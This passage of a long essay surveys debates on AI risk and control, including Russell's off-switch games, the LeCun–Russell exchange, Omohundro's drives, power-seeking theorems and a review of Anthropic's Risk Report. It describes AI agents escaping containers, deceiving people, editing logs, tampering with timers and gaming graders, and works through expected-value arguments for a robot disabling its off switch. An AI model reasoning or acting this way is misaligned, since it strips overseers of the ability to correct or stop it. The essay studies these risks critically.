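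The agents in this account need not have wanted to rule anybody. They had reason enough to break out of their containers because the containers stood between them and a better score. Pinker was right about the psychology but wrong to think that the danger depended on it. The incident fits Bostrom's broader claim less well. One agent was told to go ahead only if it accepted what the agents called "permadeath", so they evidently did not protect their survival in all circumstances. Bostrom had allowed for this, writing that a program that can be copied may have little reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as something goes on pursuing the goal.

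### A capable machine with the wrong objective

Like Pinker, Russell was impatient with stories about malicious machines. In his essay for Edge, he wrote that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". He gave Quanta Magazine the example of a household robot that cooks the cat because the fridge is empty and the children are hungry.

Suppose a robot scores each plan for dinner at 100 points minus the number of minutes it takes. Ordering delivery takes 40 minutes and scores 60. Going to the shop takes 70 and scores 30. Cooking the cat takes 25 and scores 75. A robot that thinks only of the shop and delivery orders delivery, which suits everyone. A more capable robot also thinks of cooking the cat, and does so because that plan scores highest. It is better at maximising the score but makes a much worse decision, because nobody included the cat's life in the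 score.

Russell restated Wiener's warning about orders in the language of modern AI. He suggested that the machine should work out the objective for itself, much as we expect a person to learn what is desirable as well as what is true. He complained that researchers treated the objective as something that came from outside, so that when a machine did something terrible they could blame the objective and praise the decision.

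Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine watches someone's behaviour and tries to infer what reward that person is pursuing. A robot that sees its owner grind coffee beans every morning should infer that the owner values coffee, at least in the morning. It learns to act so that its owner gets what the owner wants, without coming to want coffee itself.

The same behaviour can fit several goals, as with the agent that ran past the coin. The owner might want the caffeine, the taste or ten quiet minutes in the kitchen, and a robot can't infer which from ordinary mornings alone. People are also inconsistent and weak-willed, as Russell admitted, so a machine that assumes they always do what is best for them will mistake some of their vices for things they value.

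Russell hoped to make this uncertainty useful. If a machine considers many possibilities for what people value and avoids serious risks, it should ask before it acts. Suppose a gardening robot thinks there is a 90% chance that its owner wants an old hedge removed, which would be worth 10 points, and a 10% chance that the owner would be horrified, at a cost of 200. Removing the hedge without asking is worth, on average,

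0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11

If asking costs one point for the interruption, and the robot leaves the hedge alone when the answer is no, asking first is worth

0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8

So the robot asks. But once it puts the chance of horror below half of one percent, it expects to lose less by acting than by asking, so it uses the saw without asking. The method protects people only while the robot is unsure about the right things.

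Pinker replied to such worries that engineers would add safeguards as they went along, using the same common sense that went into food processors and table saws. Russell partly agreed. He thought there was a huge economic incentive to get values right, since one or two cases of a household robot cooking a cat would be enough to ruin the market. This incentive works for faults that customers can see, but less well for those that appear only when the machine becomes more capable. Russell said he did not know whether values that kept one generation of machines in order would still be good enough for the next.

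He also thought that learning human values should be no harder than learning how the rest of the world works, because books, films and the web contain so much about what people do and what they think of it. Language models have since confirmed both this and Hibbard's similar argument, but a model that has learned what people value does not always act on it.

Russell said it would be fairly easy to prove that the Atari agent could never change its goal of increasing the score, because it could act only inside the game. The proof is harder for a machine that can reach whatever produces its score. Such a machine might take control of its own reward, which researchers call wire-heading. A program with a robot arm, for example, might open up the Atari console. Ruling this out would require proving that the machine will never do something it is able to do. If the machine can also rewrite itself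 into any other program, the proof may be impossible, because Turing showed that no general method can answer some questions about what an arbitrary program will do. Ten years later, o3 had access to the program that timed its work and interfered with that program.

### How much time was there?

Hassabis and his co-founders Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman tried to calm both camps. In *General Purpose Learning Machines* (2015), they wrote that some people thought human-level AI was just around the corner, and answered, "It's not." They expected it to take "a generation of talented researchers". That would disappoint the optimists but give the field time to deal with "subtle safety and ethical questions", which they thought already deserved serious attention. Hassabis told a London audience that November that he had talked at length with Hawking, who seemed quite reassured.

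Russell answered the argument that such machines were too far off to worry about with a story from nuclear physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilárd read the remark, went for a walk, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an expert's confidence is weak evidence that a technology is far off, but it does not show that the technology is close. Pinker listed things that experts had expected and never got, including nuclear-powered cars and underwater cities.

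Bostrom's answer is better because it doesn't depend on a date. People need to learn to control such machines before they learn to build them, so even a long wait won't be enough if the control problem takes longer to solve. Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, said there was little information about when superintelligence would arrive and that people should spread their guesses over a wide range of dates. He wanted to recruit talented people to work on control early. In practice, DeepMind's founders wanted something close to this, though they sounded much calmer.

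Gill Pratt, a roboticist at the US defence research agency DARPA, pointed to what machines could not yet do. Pratt told Player.One that they could tell a soda bottle from a pair of glasses, but "they don't know what the purpose of the soda bottle is". Pratt accepted that the fears might be legitimate at some point and only wanted people to understand how far machines still had to go. This was accurate in 2015 but no longer is, because any current language model can explain what a soda bottle is for. The limitation was also never quite an argument for safety, since Russell's robot is dangerous precisely because it doesn't understand why people keep cats.

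Richard Loosemore, who worked on AI safety himself, made a more ambitious objection. Loosemore (2016), in *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, attacked the step from the Atari player to a superhuman machine that reward controls. His target was a passage by Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who imagined a future version that could tamper with its own reward sensor and avoid being shut down. Loosemore thought nobody could build such a machine, for two reasons:

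- Psychologists had already tried. For decades, behaviourists explained what people and animals do by the rewards that followed. They gave up by the 1960s, because rewards for most human behaviour arrive far too late, and because whatever machinery the theorists added to fix this ended up doing all the work.
- The method would not scale. In his estimate, Atari games needed tens of thousands of processor cores, and an artificial rat that could get by in the real world would need more than all the computing power on the planet. To match Winnie the Pooh, you would have to turn every molecule in the universe into a computer.

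Readers replied in the comments that Loosemore had confused a problem with one way of solving it. "Reinforcement learning" covers any method that learns to get more reward, and the method can include as much prediction and planning as its designers can build. Loosemore answered that once the rest of the machine was that clever, it made no sense to base the final decision on a single number. A teenager who redefines "trash" to avoid taking it out soon learns that this doesn't work, and a well-designed machine would have similar checks.

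The commenters' other, stronger reply was that the argument for danger does not depend on reinforcement learning, because any system that acts on preferences can satisfy them in ways its designers would hate. Loosemore thought designers could prevent this by adding one goal that limits how far the system may pursue any subgoal. One reader asked how you would specify that limit even for chess, and whether using the queen would count as excessive power.

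Loosemore's estimate of the computing power required now looks wrong. Reinforcement learning helps to train the leading language models, which can do far more than Winnie the Pooh. But those models learn from human text first, so they don't refute his narrower claim that reward alone can't produce a general intelligence. David Silver's company is in effect betting more than a billion dollars that this claim is also wrong.

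### A tool with an off switch

In June 2015 Suleyman told a machine-learning event in London that AI was a tool that people control. Unlike Pratt and Loosemore, he did not rely on the machines being weak. Others in the industry also expected people to keep control by using the off switch. Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, replied to Musk and Hawking by asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" and said that people would then turn the computers off. Shermer (2017), in *Apocalypse A.I*, quoted this with approval and mentioned that DeepMind had been working on a "big red button".

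Wiener had answered Schmidt in 1960, when he wrote that the power to stop a machine is little use to people who don't know when to use it. This problem appeared in practice with the agents that edited their logs in 2026. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that even a tool designed only to answer yes or no might have processes inside it that pursue goals. When Khatchadourian asked at a Royal Society meeting whether people could control an AI, the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that less intelligent things did not have "a good track record" of controlling more intelligent ones. He allowed one exception, a baby's control of its mother, which has a biological basis.

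Calling AI a tool describes how its makers intend to use it. Whether it remains a tool depends on how much they let it do without asking, and commercial pressure encourages them to let it do more. Hassabis himself told Borenstein that he hoped a phone would plan a whole trip to Europe and book all the flights and hotels.

Shermer also quoted the engineer Alan Winfield, who listed what would have to happen before there was a problem. People build a human-level AI, it comes to understand how it works, it makes itself superintelligent, it starts to consume resources, and we fail to pull the plug. Winfield called the whole chain "improbable". That depends on the links. If each of the five has a probability of 50% given the ones before it, the chain has a probability of

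0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

If each of Winfield's five conditions has an 80% chance of being met once the earlier ones are, the chance of all five is 33%. At 90% each, it is 59%. Winfield gave no figures. A long list of conditions makes any outcome sound unlikely, and some of these are unnecessary, since a machine that never redesigns itself can still do a lot of damage.

### The forecasts eleven years on

Many of the objections from 2014 to 2016 relied on a forecast, so they can be checked. Khatchadourian collected several of the objections below.

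| Forecaster | Forecast | What had happened by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tomaso Poggio, MIT, October 2014 | Describing the content of an image needs at least 20 more years of research | Google announced a system that wrote captions a month later |
| Musk, 2014 | Serious danger within five years, ten at most | No disaster by 2024 |
| Oren Etzioni, Allen Institute for AI, 2015 | Nobody responsible expects "anything remotely like A.I." in five to ten years | Language models could converse and write programs well before 2025 |
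| Hassabis, 2015 | Worrying technology is "many many decades away" | Agents broke out of their containers after 11 years |
| Hinton, 2015 | Human-level AI no sooner than 2070 | Hinton has abandoned the forecast |
| Richard Sutton, 2015 | 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030, 10% chance of never | Still open |

Poggio argued that Google's system only associated objects with words and did not understand what it saw. "Maybe human intelligence is the same thing," he told Khatchadourian, "in which case I am wrong."

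Apart from Musk, most people who estimated how far off advanced AI was underestimated the pace of progress. Pinker, who also underestimated it, called progress in AI "hype-defyingly slow" and doubted that anyone would ever have a sustained economic reason to duplicate human intelligence, since a machine that drives a car has no need to attract a mate. Companies have since found it profitable to build general systems. DeepMind's founders have a better record, because the generation they estimated has not yet passed and they never treated the wait as a reason to do nothing. Musk's estimate of ten years was too short, but it was closer than Hinton's.

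These failures count against the objections about timing but don't settle the ones about motives. Pinker could be right that intelligence brings no wish to dominate even if the machines arrive early. But his case against worrying also assumed "plenty of time for feedback", with people making adjustments at every stage, and there has been less time than he thought.

### Where they stand now

Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and said he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away. That year Hassabis and Legg signed a one-sentence public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

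Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, described advanced AI in September 2026 as a potential "new silicon species", according to Eastern Eye's *AI Could Become a ‘New Silicon Species’, Says Mustafa Suleyman* (2026). In an essay that month he called controlling something more intelligent than all of humanity "an immense challenge, far greater than anything we've ever faced". In 2015 he had presented human control as a fact about AI, but he now thinks people could lose it. He still holds to the idea of AI as a tool. He writes that AIs are "internally hollow", with no feelings or underlying motivations, and that they must remain so.

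Suleyman's main target is Anthropic, which trains its Claude models on a document that describes their moral status as uncertain. He argues that a machine that believes it has rights may be impossible to control. He also calls the reasoning circular, because developers who train a model to express doubt about its own status can't then treat its doubts as evidence. Anthropic's stated position is that the question of Claude's moral status is "live enough to warrant caution".

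Suleyman is right about the circularity, though the same applies to a model trained to deny that it has feelings. His argument about control is harder to assess. He thinks matters would be much worse if AIs believed they had rights. That is plausible, but his best evidence that AI is hard to control is the agents that broke into Hugging Face. By his own description, they were hollow, and they deceived people and escaped without any such belief.

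He returned to the subject on 1 November with an essay on X against building conscious superintelligence. Sina's *微软AI负责人警告：别让AI拥有自己的意识* (2026) reported that he wrote that developers must immediately tell the public if there is ever evidence that an AI is conscious. A week later, he said he would consider giving AI models rights if he saw such evidence, according to Landymore's *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* (2026).

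## LeCun and Russell on whether machines would protect themselves, 2019

On 26 September 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, that machines would have no urge to take over. Steven Pinker had made much the same argument in 2015, but Zador and LeCun put more weight on evolution. They argued that animals try to survive because natural selection built that instinct into their nervous systems. Intelligence, in their view, is a separate adaptation, like horns or claws, and only helps an animal get what it already wants. Because AI systems never went through natural selection, they wrote, their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

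Zador and LeCun used examples from other clever animals to argue that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females do not seek dominance either. Zador and LeCun worried more about AI weapons and lost jobs, and thought that stories about AI takeover distracted people from these problems.

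The animals do show that intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate. But self-protection is different from dominance, and an orangutan with no interest in rank will still run from a tiger. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine had a reason to protect itself without any instinct to do so.

### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) had described such a reason more than ten years earlier. *The Basic AI Drives*, published in February 2008, listed several "drives" that he expected in advanced AI of any design, meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

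In March 2008 Omohundro explained the idea at a workshop in Memphis, in a talk he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). His example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It will try to stop anyone from turning it off, because then it couldn't play. It will also try to get more energy, matter and computing time to help it play, and its goal gives it no reason to care who gets hurt. It will guard the goal itself too, because a future version with a different goal might not play chess at all. The goal of playing more chess is enough to make the robot behave this way, without the endless desire for reward that Itamar Arel's adversary needed.

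Omohundro also argued that capable machines would come to act as if they were maximising a single score. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could make three trips at $100 each and end up where it started, having spent $300. A machine able to examine and rewrite itself would have a reason to remove such inconsistencies before anyone exploited them.

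That argument doesn't specify what the score contains. A machine that puts a high value on leaving its off switch alone can be perfectly consistent. Omohundro's definition of a drive allows for this, since designers may be able to counteract a drive. LeCun and Stuart Russell went on to dispute how easily designers could do so.

### The exchange on Facebook

LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the discussion under his post. Elliot Olds, a commenter, began by saying that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown because shutdown would stop it making money.

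Russell turned this into a small mathematical model, a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between situations by choosing actions and the model specifies all the probabilities and rewards. Russell's agent gets a reward only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, "however small", that a human will switch it off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The agent's best plan is to press the button. Russell said the agent needs no hatred or survival instinct to do this, only the goal of fetching the coffee.

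Yoshua Bengio, who had recently shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, asked LeCun what he made of Russell's point. LeCun gave five replies:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself, and you can turn it off.
2. Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards.
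3. They would have to be rather incompetent not to include a way of adding new terms to the objective when bad behaviour appeared. Education and laws do this for people.
4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and its size and needs leave it open to attack. A virus is far less intelligent than you are and can still kill you.
5. A second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

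Russell had told *Vanity Fair* that people had explained the argument to LeCun "in very simple terms", which annoyed LeCun. He answered that he understood it perfectly well, but that it mattered only in a fantasy world where people who were clever enough to build a superintelligence would foolishly give it a moronic objective.

The fifth reply is overstated. AlphaZero's general method beat the specialised Stockfish, though each copy of AlphaZero trained on only one game. A guard machine also has to identify which machine has gone wrong, and its own objective may contain mistakes.

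Zador asked why attacking the human would be the best plan. He argued that a robot that was not all-powerful would risk retaliation, perhaps from robots built to protect people, while an all-powerful one could simply put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that pressing the button was optimal in the model as he had defined it, and that Zador was in effect denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. He added that a robot nobody could ever switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid. Zador offered a better analogy. If the problem is to find two numbers that add up to 4, the killer robot is like the answer 642 and −638, which is correct but hardly the first one you would think of.

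Russell and Zador were answering different questions, since Russell had proved something about a model and Zador doubted that the world resembled that model. The AI researcher Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, later complained that nobody in the debate had noticed they should be arguing about how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, or that a machine will learn to seek power.

LeCun compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes would kill people. He agreed that they would, but asked why anyone would leave out the brakes. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, similarly asked why people would build machines that did not share their values. "That's what we are doing, all the time," Russell replied, and gave the example of social-media systems that choose posts to get the most clicks.

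LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He saw this as ordinary engineering, in which people notice a bad effect and correct it. Russell thought it proved his own case, because people who were not stupid had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people for hours a day. The example supports Russell's point that designers can fail to foresee the effects of an objective, and LeCun's that they can correct it later. But it supports LeCun only for software that does nothing to stop its owners from correcting it.

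LeCun then said that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell's counterexample was climate change, which many people regard as at least close to an existential threat and which no oil company set out to cause.

Bengio thought the two sides might differ mainly in how much risk they would accept. LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing any mismatch in values, but Russell was not. When Bengio suggested that a very capable AI might foil people's attempts to set its objective, LeCun proposed having an equally capable AI set it. He likened this to a training method in which one network produces images and a second judges them. Bengio, who had helped invent that method, pointed out that such judges tend to be biased. If the judge stays fixed, the first network may end up producing the same thing over and over. The o3 models that learned to satisfy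 their grader have since strengthened this objection.

Toward the end, LeCun listed points on which he and Russell perhaps agreed. Nobody can predict every consequence of an objective, so people must be able to change it and must change it when bad effects appear. Training a machine through simple interaction should be one way to make small changes. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a very powerful machine whose objective was bad and "(somehow) un-modifiable".

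A machine that guards its goal, as Omohundro's chess robot does, would resist the repair. LeCun's third reply therefore assumes that the machine will cooperate, which was the point in dispute.

### The coffee robot in numbers

A milder version of Russell's example shows what LeCun's brakes can do. Suppose a cup of coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and there is a 10% chance that someone switches it off before it delivers the cup. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect

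0.9 × 1 = 0.90

Disabling the switch takes a little effort, which costs 0.01, but makes delivery certain:

1 − 0.01 = 0.99

So it disables the switch. (Russell's "however small" holds only if disabling costs nothing. Here the robot would not bother if the risk were below 1%.) LeCun's remedy is to add a term to the objective, such as a penalty of 0.2 for disabling the switch. That option is now worth

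1 − 0.01 − 0.2 = 0.79

and the robot leaves the switch alone. No one has to build a second robot, and the designers needed only one line of code.

But they also had to choose the right number for the penalty and name the right action. The table shows what happens when the penalty stays the same and something else changes.

| Case, with a penalty of 0.2 | Leave people free to switch it off | Prevent them |
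| --- | --- | --- |
| One cup, 10% risk | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| One cup, 30% risk | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| 100 cups, 10% risk of a permanent shutdown before the first | 90 | 99.79 |
| One cup, 10% risk, robot locks the kitchen door at a cost of 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

In the second case, the penalty fails because the owner has become more likely to use the switch. The robot may be behaving badly, which is when the switch matters most. The third case weakens LeCun's first reply, since a robot with a standing job always has more coffee to fetch. In the last case, the penalty doesn't apply because the robot never touches the switch.

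A strict rule would deal with the first two failures. LeCun has since moved in that direction. In a statement quoted in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), he says that AI systems should be built so that they "can do nothing else" but fulfil the goals people give them, and must obey safety guardrails. A rule against disabling the switch works however much coffee is at stake. But it also has to cover the kitchen door and anything else a cleverer robot might think of that its designers did not. The designers also have to make sure the trained machine follows the rule.

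### A robot that is unsure what you want

Russell didn't want designers to guess the right penalty. He said in the exchange that there was no hope of working out the correct objective in advance and installing it. His alternative, developed in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, was his earlier proposal for a machine that learns what people value by watching them and stays unsure of the answer.

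Russell and his colleagues expressed this as a game for two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to ask questions, which neither would have if the robot only watched.

The off switch then becomes useful to the robot. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that its owner wants coffee, worth 1, and a 20% chance that the noise of the grinder will wake a sick child, at a cost of 2. If it disables the switch and makes the coffee regardless, it can expect

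0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4

If it leaves the switch working, and the owner uses it only when the coffee is a bad idea, it can expect

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

The robot leaves its off switch working because the owner has information that it lacks. Nobody had to foresee the child or write a penalty for locking the kitchen door, because locking the door would also deprive the robot of that information.

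This depends on the owner being a fairly good judge. If the owner makes the wrong choice a third of the time, in either direction, leaving the switch alone is also worth only 0.4, and if the owner errs more often than that, the robot does better to ignore the owner. As with the gardening robot, the protection lasts only while the robot is unsure. Once it is certain that the owner wants coffee, a 10% chance of a mistaken shutdown brings back the original figures, 0.90 against 0.99. A robot that is confidently wrong about human values would make the same calculation. *Instrumental Convergence*, a research report on the subject, calls the approach fragile because it may fail if the robot's model of people is wrong.

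LeCun and Russell disagreed less than they seemed to. Both wanted people to be able to correct a machine's objectives. LeCun expected engineers to keep that power, and Russell wanted the machine to have a reason to allow the correction.

### Do most goals favour power?

Russell's coffee robot is one example, and Zador could reasonably ask how typical it is. Turner and colleagues tried to answer this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019, revised over the next two years). They asked for what share of all possible goals an agent would do best to stay switched on and keep its options open.

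A small example shows how staying on can be best for most goals simply because it leads to more outcomes, even if nobody programmed a survival instinct. An agent can let someone shut it down, which leads to one final outcome, or it can stay on and choose among three others. Four different rewards can be assigned to these outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward requires staying on. Staying on is therefore best for 75% of these goals. If it led to 99 outcomes instead of three, it would be best for 99%.

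Turner and colleagues defined an agent's power in a position as the reward it could obtain from there by acting perfectly, averaged over possible goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the switched-off position in the small world has a power of 1/2 and the other position has 3/4. They proved that most goals favour the choice with more options in environments with certain symmetries, where that choice leaves open copies of all the other choice's options and some additional ones.

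In some environments, the move that leads to more power is less likely to be the best one. An appendix gives an example in which that move leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and the other move leads to a position with a power of 2/3.

The theorem's other assumptions are also strong. The agent must see the whole situation and act perfectly, which no trained program does. "Most goals" means most of the ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, including a huge number that no designer would choose, and companies do not pick a robot's objective at random. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that similar results hold for many agents that are not optimal, provided that whoever sets their goals could easily have given them different ones. Turner has since criticised the earlier paper for treating reward as the thing a trained agent aims at, an assumption that fails for the agent that ran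 past the coin.

Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), also thinks the theorems assume too much about agents' goals and the decisions they face. He still thinks the idea contains an important truth, and expects it to predict behaviour best when agents have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. That would help explain why Zador found the idea implausible, since a robot with a small chance of success and a large chance of retaliation has little to gain from a fight.

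The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most careful case against relying on these results in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. The theorems mainly concern the first claim, but catastrophe would require the third to be true. Thorstad writes that more money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

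He expects language models to have scruples of this kind too. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right reasons. This is weak evidence of how a model would act, since the later copy of o3 also knew what its developers wanted when it broke its promise. OpenAI's agents did something rather like robbing the bank when they broke into Hugging Face.

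Even so, breaking into a company is much less extreme than trying to rule the world, and Thorstad is right that no theorem shows that a system that would do the first would also do the second. But his comparison with people is less reassuring than it seems. Most people would not rob a bank, and they can usually stop those who do. If a company runs millions of copies of one model, they may all have the same weakness.

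### What current models do, and METR's review

In tests, some recent language models have resisted or sabotaged attempts to shut them down, according to *Instrumental Convergence*. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also behaved partly as Omohundro had predicted. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the incident, said they had no specific plan for using better internet access but worked hard to get it because it might be generally useful to the group. They were less consistent about their own survival, as their talk of "permadeath" showed.

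In 2019 LeCun said that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Designers trained a system in advance, he said, and it then did its task but could not invent new strategies in the real world. That was broadly true then, and a good reason not to expect a coffee robot to attack anyone soon. Agents now do invent such strategies, so safety depends more on how capable they are and how well people train and monitor them.

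Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. It called severe misalignment that was both widespread and undetected "very unlikely", but said that if it existed, preventing a catastrophe was only "somewhat likely".

METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with it, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

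The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR did not examine the models for it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions.

Their reasoning is closer to LeCun's fourth reply, that a machine's power has limits, than to his confidence in brakes. Such limits can change, and Anthropic listed as a weakness of its own argument that the relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

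## The view that humans and machines will co-evolve

LeCun and Russell disagreed about how to keep machines correctable, but both assumed that people would keep giving the orders. Co-evolution is an older idea that doesn't depend on this assumption. On this view, the makers of machines will also have changed by the time a machine could defy them. Samuel Butler published a version of the idea in 1863.

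The word "co-evolution" covers three claims:

1. Each side changes the other.
2. The change benefits both.
3. Humans remain in charge.

The first claim doesn't imply the other two. Foxes and rabbits, for example, have made each other faster without being partners.

### Butler's clocks and watches

Butler was an English writer who spent four years in New Zealand. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he got a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* there soon after it came out. In June 1863 he published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper The Press, under the name Cellarius. He argued that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. The watch is descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and if everyone came to prefer watches, clocks would become extinct, as the dinosaurs did. This could happen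 without clocks having any wishes, because people breed machines by keeping some and scrapping others.

He expected machines to become dominant. People were creating their own successors, he wrote, and would one day be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He thought the machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. But they would depend on people only until they could reproduce by themselves, which he thought very remote. He then called for the destruction of every machine, and said that if people found this impossible, it proved that they were already slaves.

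Butler was partly joking. He also claimed that eating meat has added far more to the happiness of animals than it has taken away. But the argument about selection is good and supports the first claim. The step from dependence to kindness is weaker, because needing someone gives you a reason to keep them alive and productive, but not necessarily to treat them well. People depend on chickens, for example, and keep most of them in conditions that few would call kind.

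In Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that has abolished advanced machinery, one writer considers the objection that machines can't really reproduce because people have to make them. He replies that red clover can't reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system. A second writer sees machines as extra limbs, so that a man with a spade is just a better-equipped man. The first writer persuades the Erewhonians, who destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years. Butler wrote in a later preface that part of the book came from another newspaper article, which had treated machines "from a different point of view".

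### The fig tree and the brick

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider thought of the computer as a second organism. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) wanted people and computers to work together as closely as the fig tree and the insect it needs to reproduce, whose larvae live and feed inside the tree's ovary. In 1957 he tracked his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting six sets of results into comparable form, then needed only seconds to see what they meant. He argued that computers could do the clerical work while people set the goals, asked the questions and judged the answers.

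Licklider expected the symbiosis to end when one partner no longer needed the other, so it would be less lasting than his fig tree comparison suggests. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. A study for the Air Force had estimated that machines would not do much military thinking by themselves before 1980. That left about five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he said the 15 might be 10 or 500. He thought those years should be the most creative and exciting in history.

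Licklider also described a less attractive arrangement, which he didn't count as symbiosis. In some existing large automated systems, the operators mainly did the jobs that nobody had managed to automate, and they helped the machines more than the machines helped them.

Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse, was closer to Butler's second thinker. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he treated a trained person and their language, tools and methods as a single system, in which a change to one part spreads to the rest. He imagined a typewriter with a pen-shaped reader that could copy any passage from an old draft. With text so easy to rearrange, a writer could start with loose thoughts and sort them later, then handle more complicated arguments, and then keep new kinds of files to support them. Engelbart also tried the reverse by tying a pencil to a brick, which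 made writing slower, larger and more tiring. He asked how commerce and government would have developed if nobody had ever had a handier pencil.

He later wrote, in a passage that Elon University quotes, that people should pay explicit attention to "the co-evolution of the Tool System and the Human System". Only the human has goals in this system, so humans are in charge by definition. That assumption is reasonable for a typewriter but less helpful for a machine with a learned goal, like the agent that ran past the coin, because such a machine can work against the person whose abilities it is supposed to extend.

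In *Improving Our Ability to Improve*, Engelbart (2003) distinguished augmentation from automation. A bulldozer doesn't automate digging, he said, because somebody still has to drive it, and driving it well takes more training than using a shovel. He complained that the computer industry valued ease of use too highly and so kept building better tricycles when people could have learned to ride bicycles. An AI agent that does a whole job on request is very easy to use, but its user may learn nothing from the work, in which case only the tool half of Engelbart's system develops.

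### Sutton on sharing power

Richard Sutton, who argues that machines should learn from experience and not from human text, spoke at the Puerto Rico meeting in January 2015. In *Creating Human-level AI*, he called sharing power "the hard problem". He defined a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if nobody forced them. Slavery is immoral and makes enemies, he argued, so people who make superintelligent slaves will have superintelligent adversaries. He concluded that people should accept that they won't control all AIs. Wiener had also compared machines to slaves, to warn that their masters would lose control.

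He expected AIs to compete and cooperate with humans much as people do with one another, and he wanted people to set up social, legal, political and cultural arrangements to make this work. "Inevitably, conventional humans will be less important," he told the audience. He advised them to lose their "sense of entitlement" and to include AIs in their circle of empathy.

Sutton's argument, by his own definition, applies only to a machine made to work against its goals. AlphaZero, for example, doesn't have to be coerced to play chess. If training goes well, a learning agent pursues what its designers want. Training often goes less well, so the adversary Sutton described is possible. But that possibility is at least as good a reason to delay building the machine as to share power with it.

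Sutton developed the idea at a 2023 event in Toronto. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton thought it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and suggested that some AIs might be more like citizens than tools. He made exceptions for systems such as self-driving cars. He argued that people with different goals usually manage to live together, so AI goals need not match ours perfectly. In the summary of another talk, *The future of AI*, he compared the politics of AI with the politics of people, and said that in both we should avoid centralised control based on fear and seek decentralised cooperation.

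There is a good case for decentralisation, because an authority that controlled all advanced AI would have enormous power over everyone else, and no rival could stop it if it gave its machines a bad objective. But people cooperate partly because nobody is strong enough to defy all the others, and Sutton's 2015 slides describe the new beings as "inevitably much more powerful than our current selves". Laws that restrain people of roughly equal strength may not restrain such beings. Rapaport's hope of negotiating with machines had a similar problem.

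Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who shared the stage with Sutton in Toronto, said there were "virtually zero instances" in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That depends on which beings you count. Human hunters probably helped wipe out the mammoth, even though they weren't hostile to it.

### Witkowski's friend and the ants

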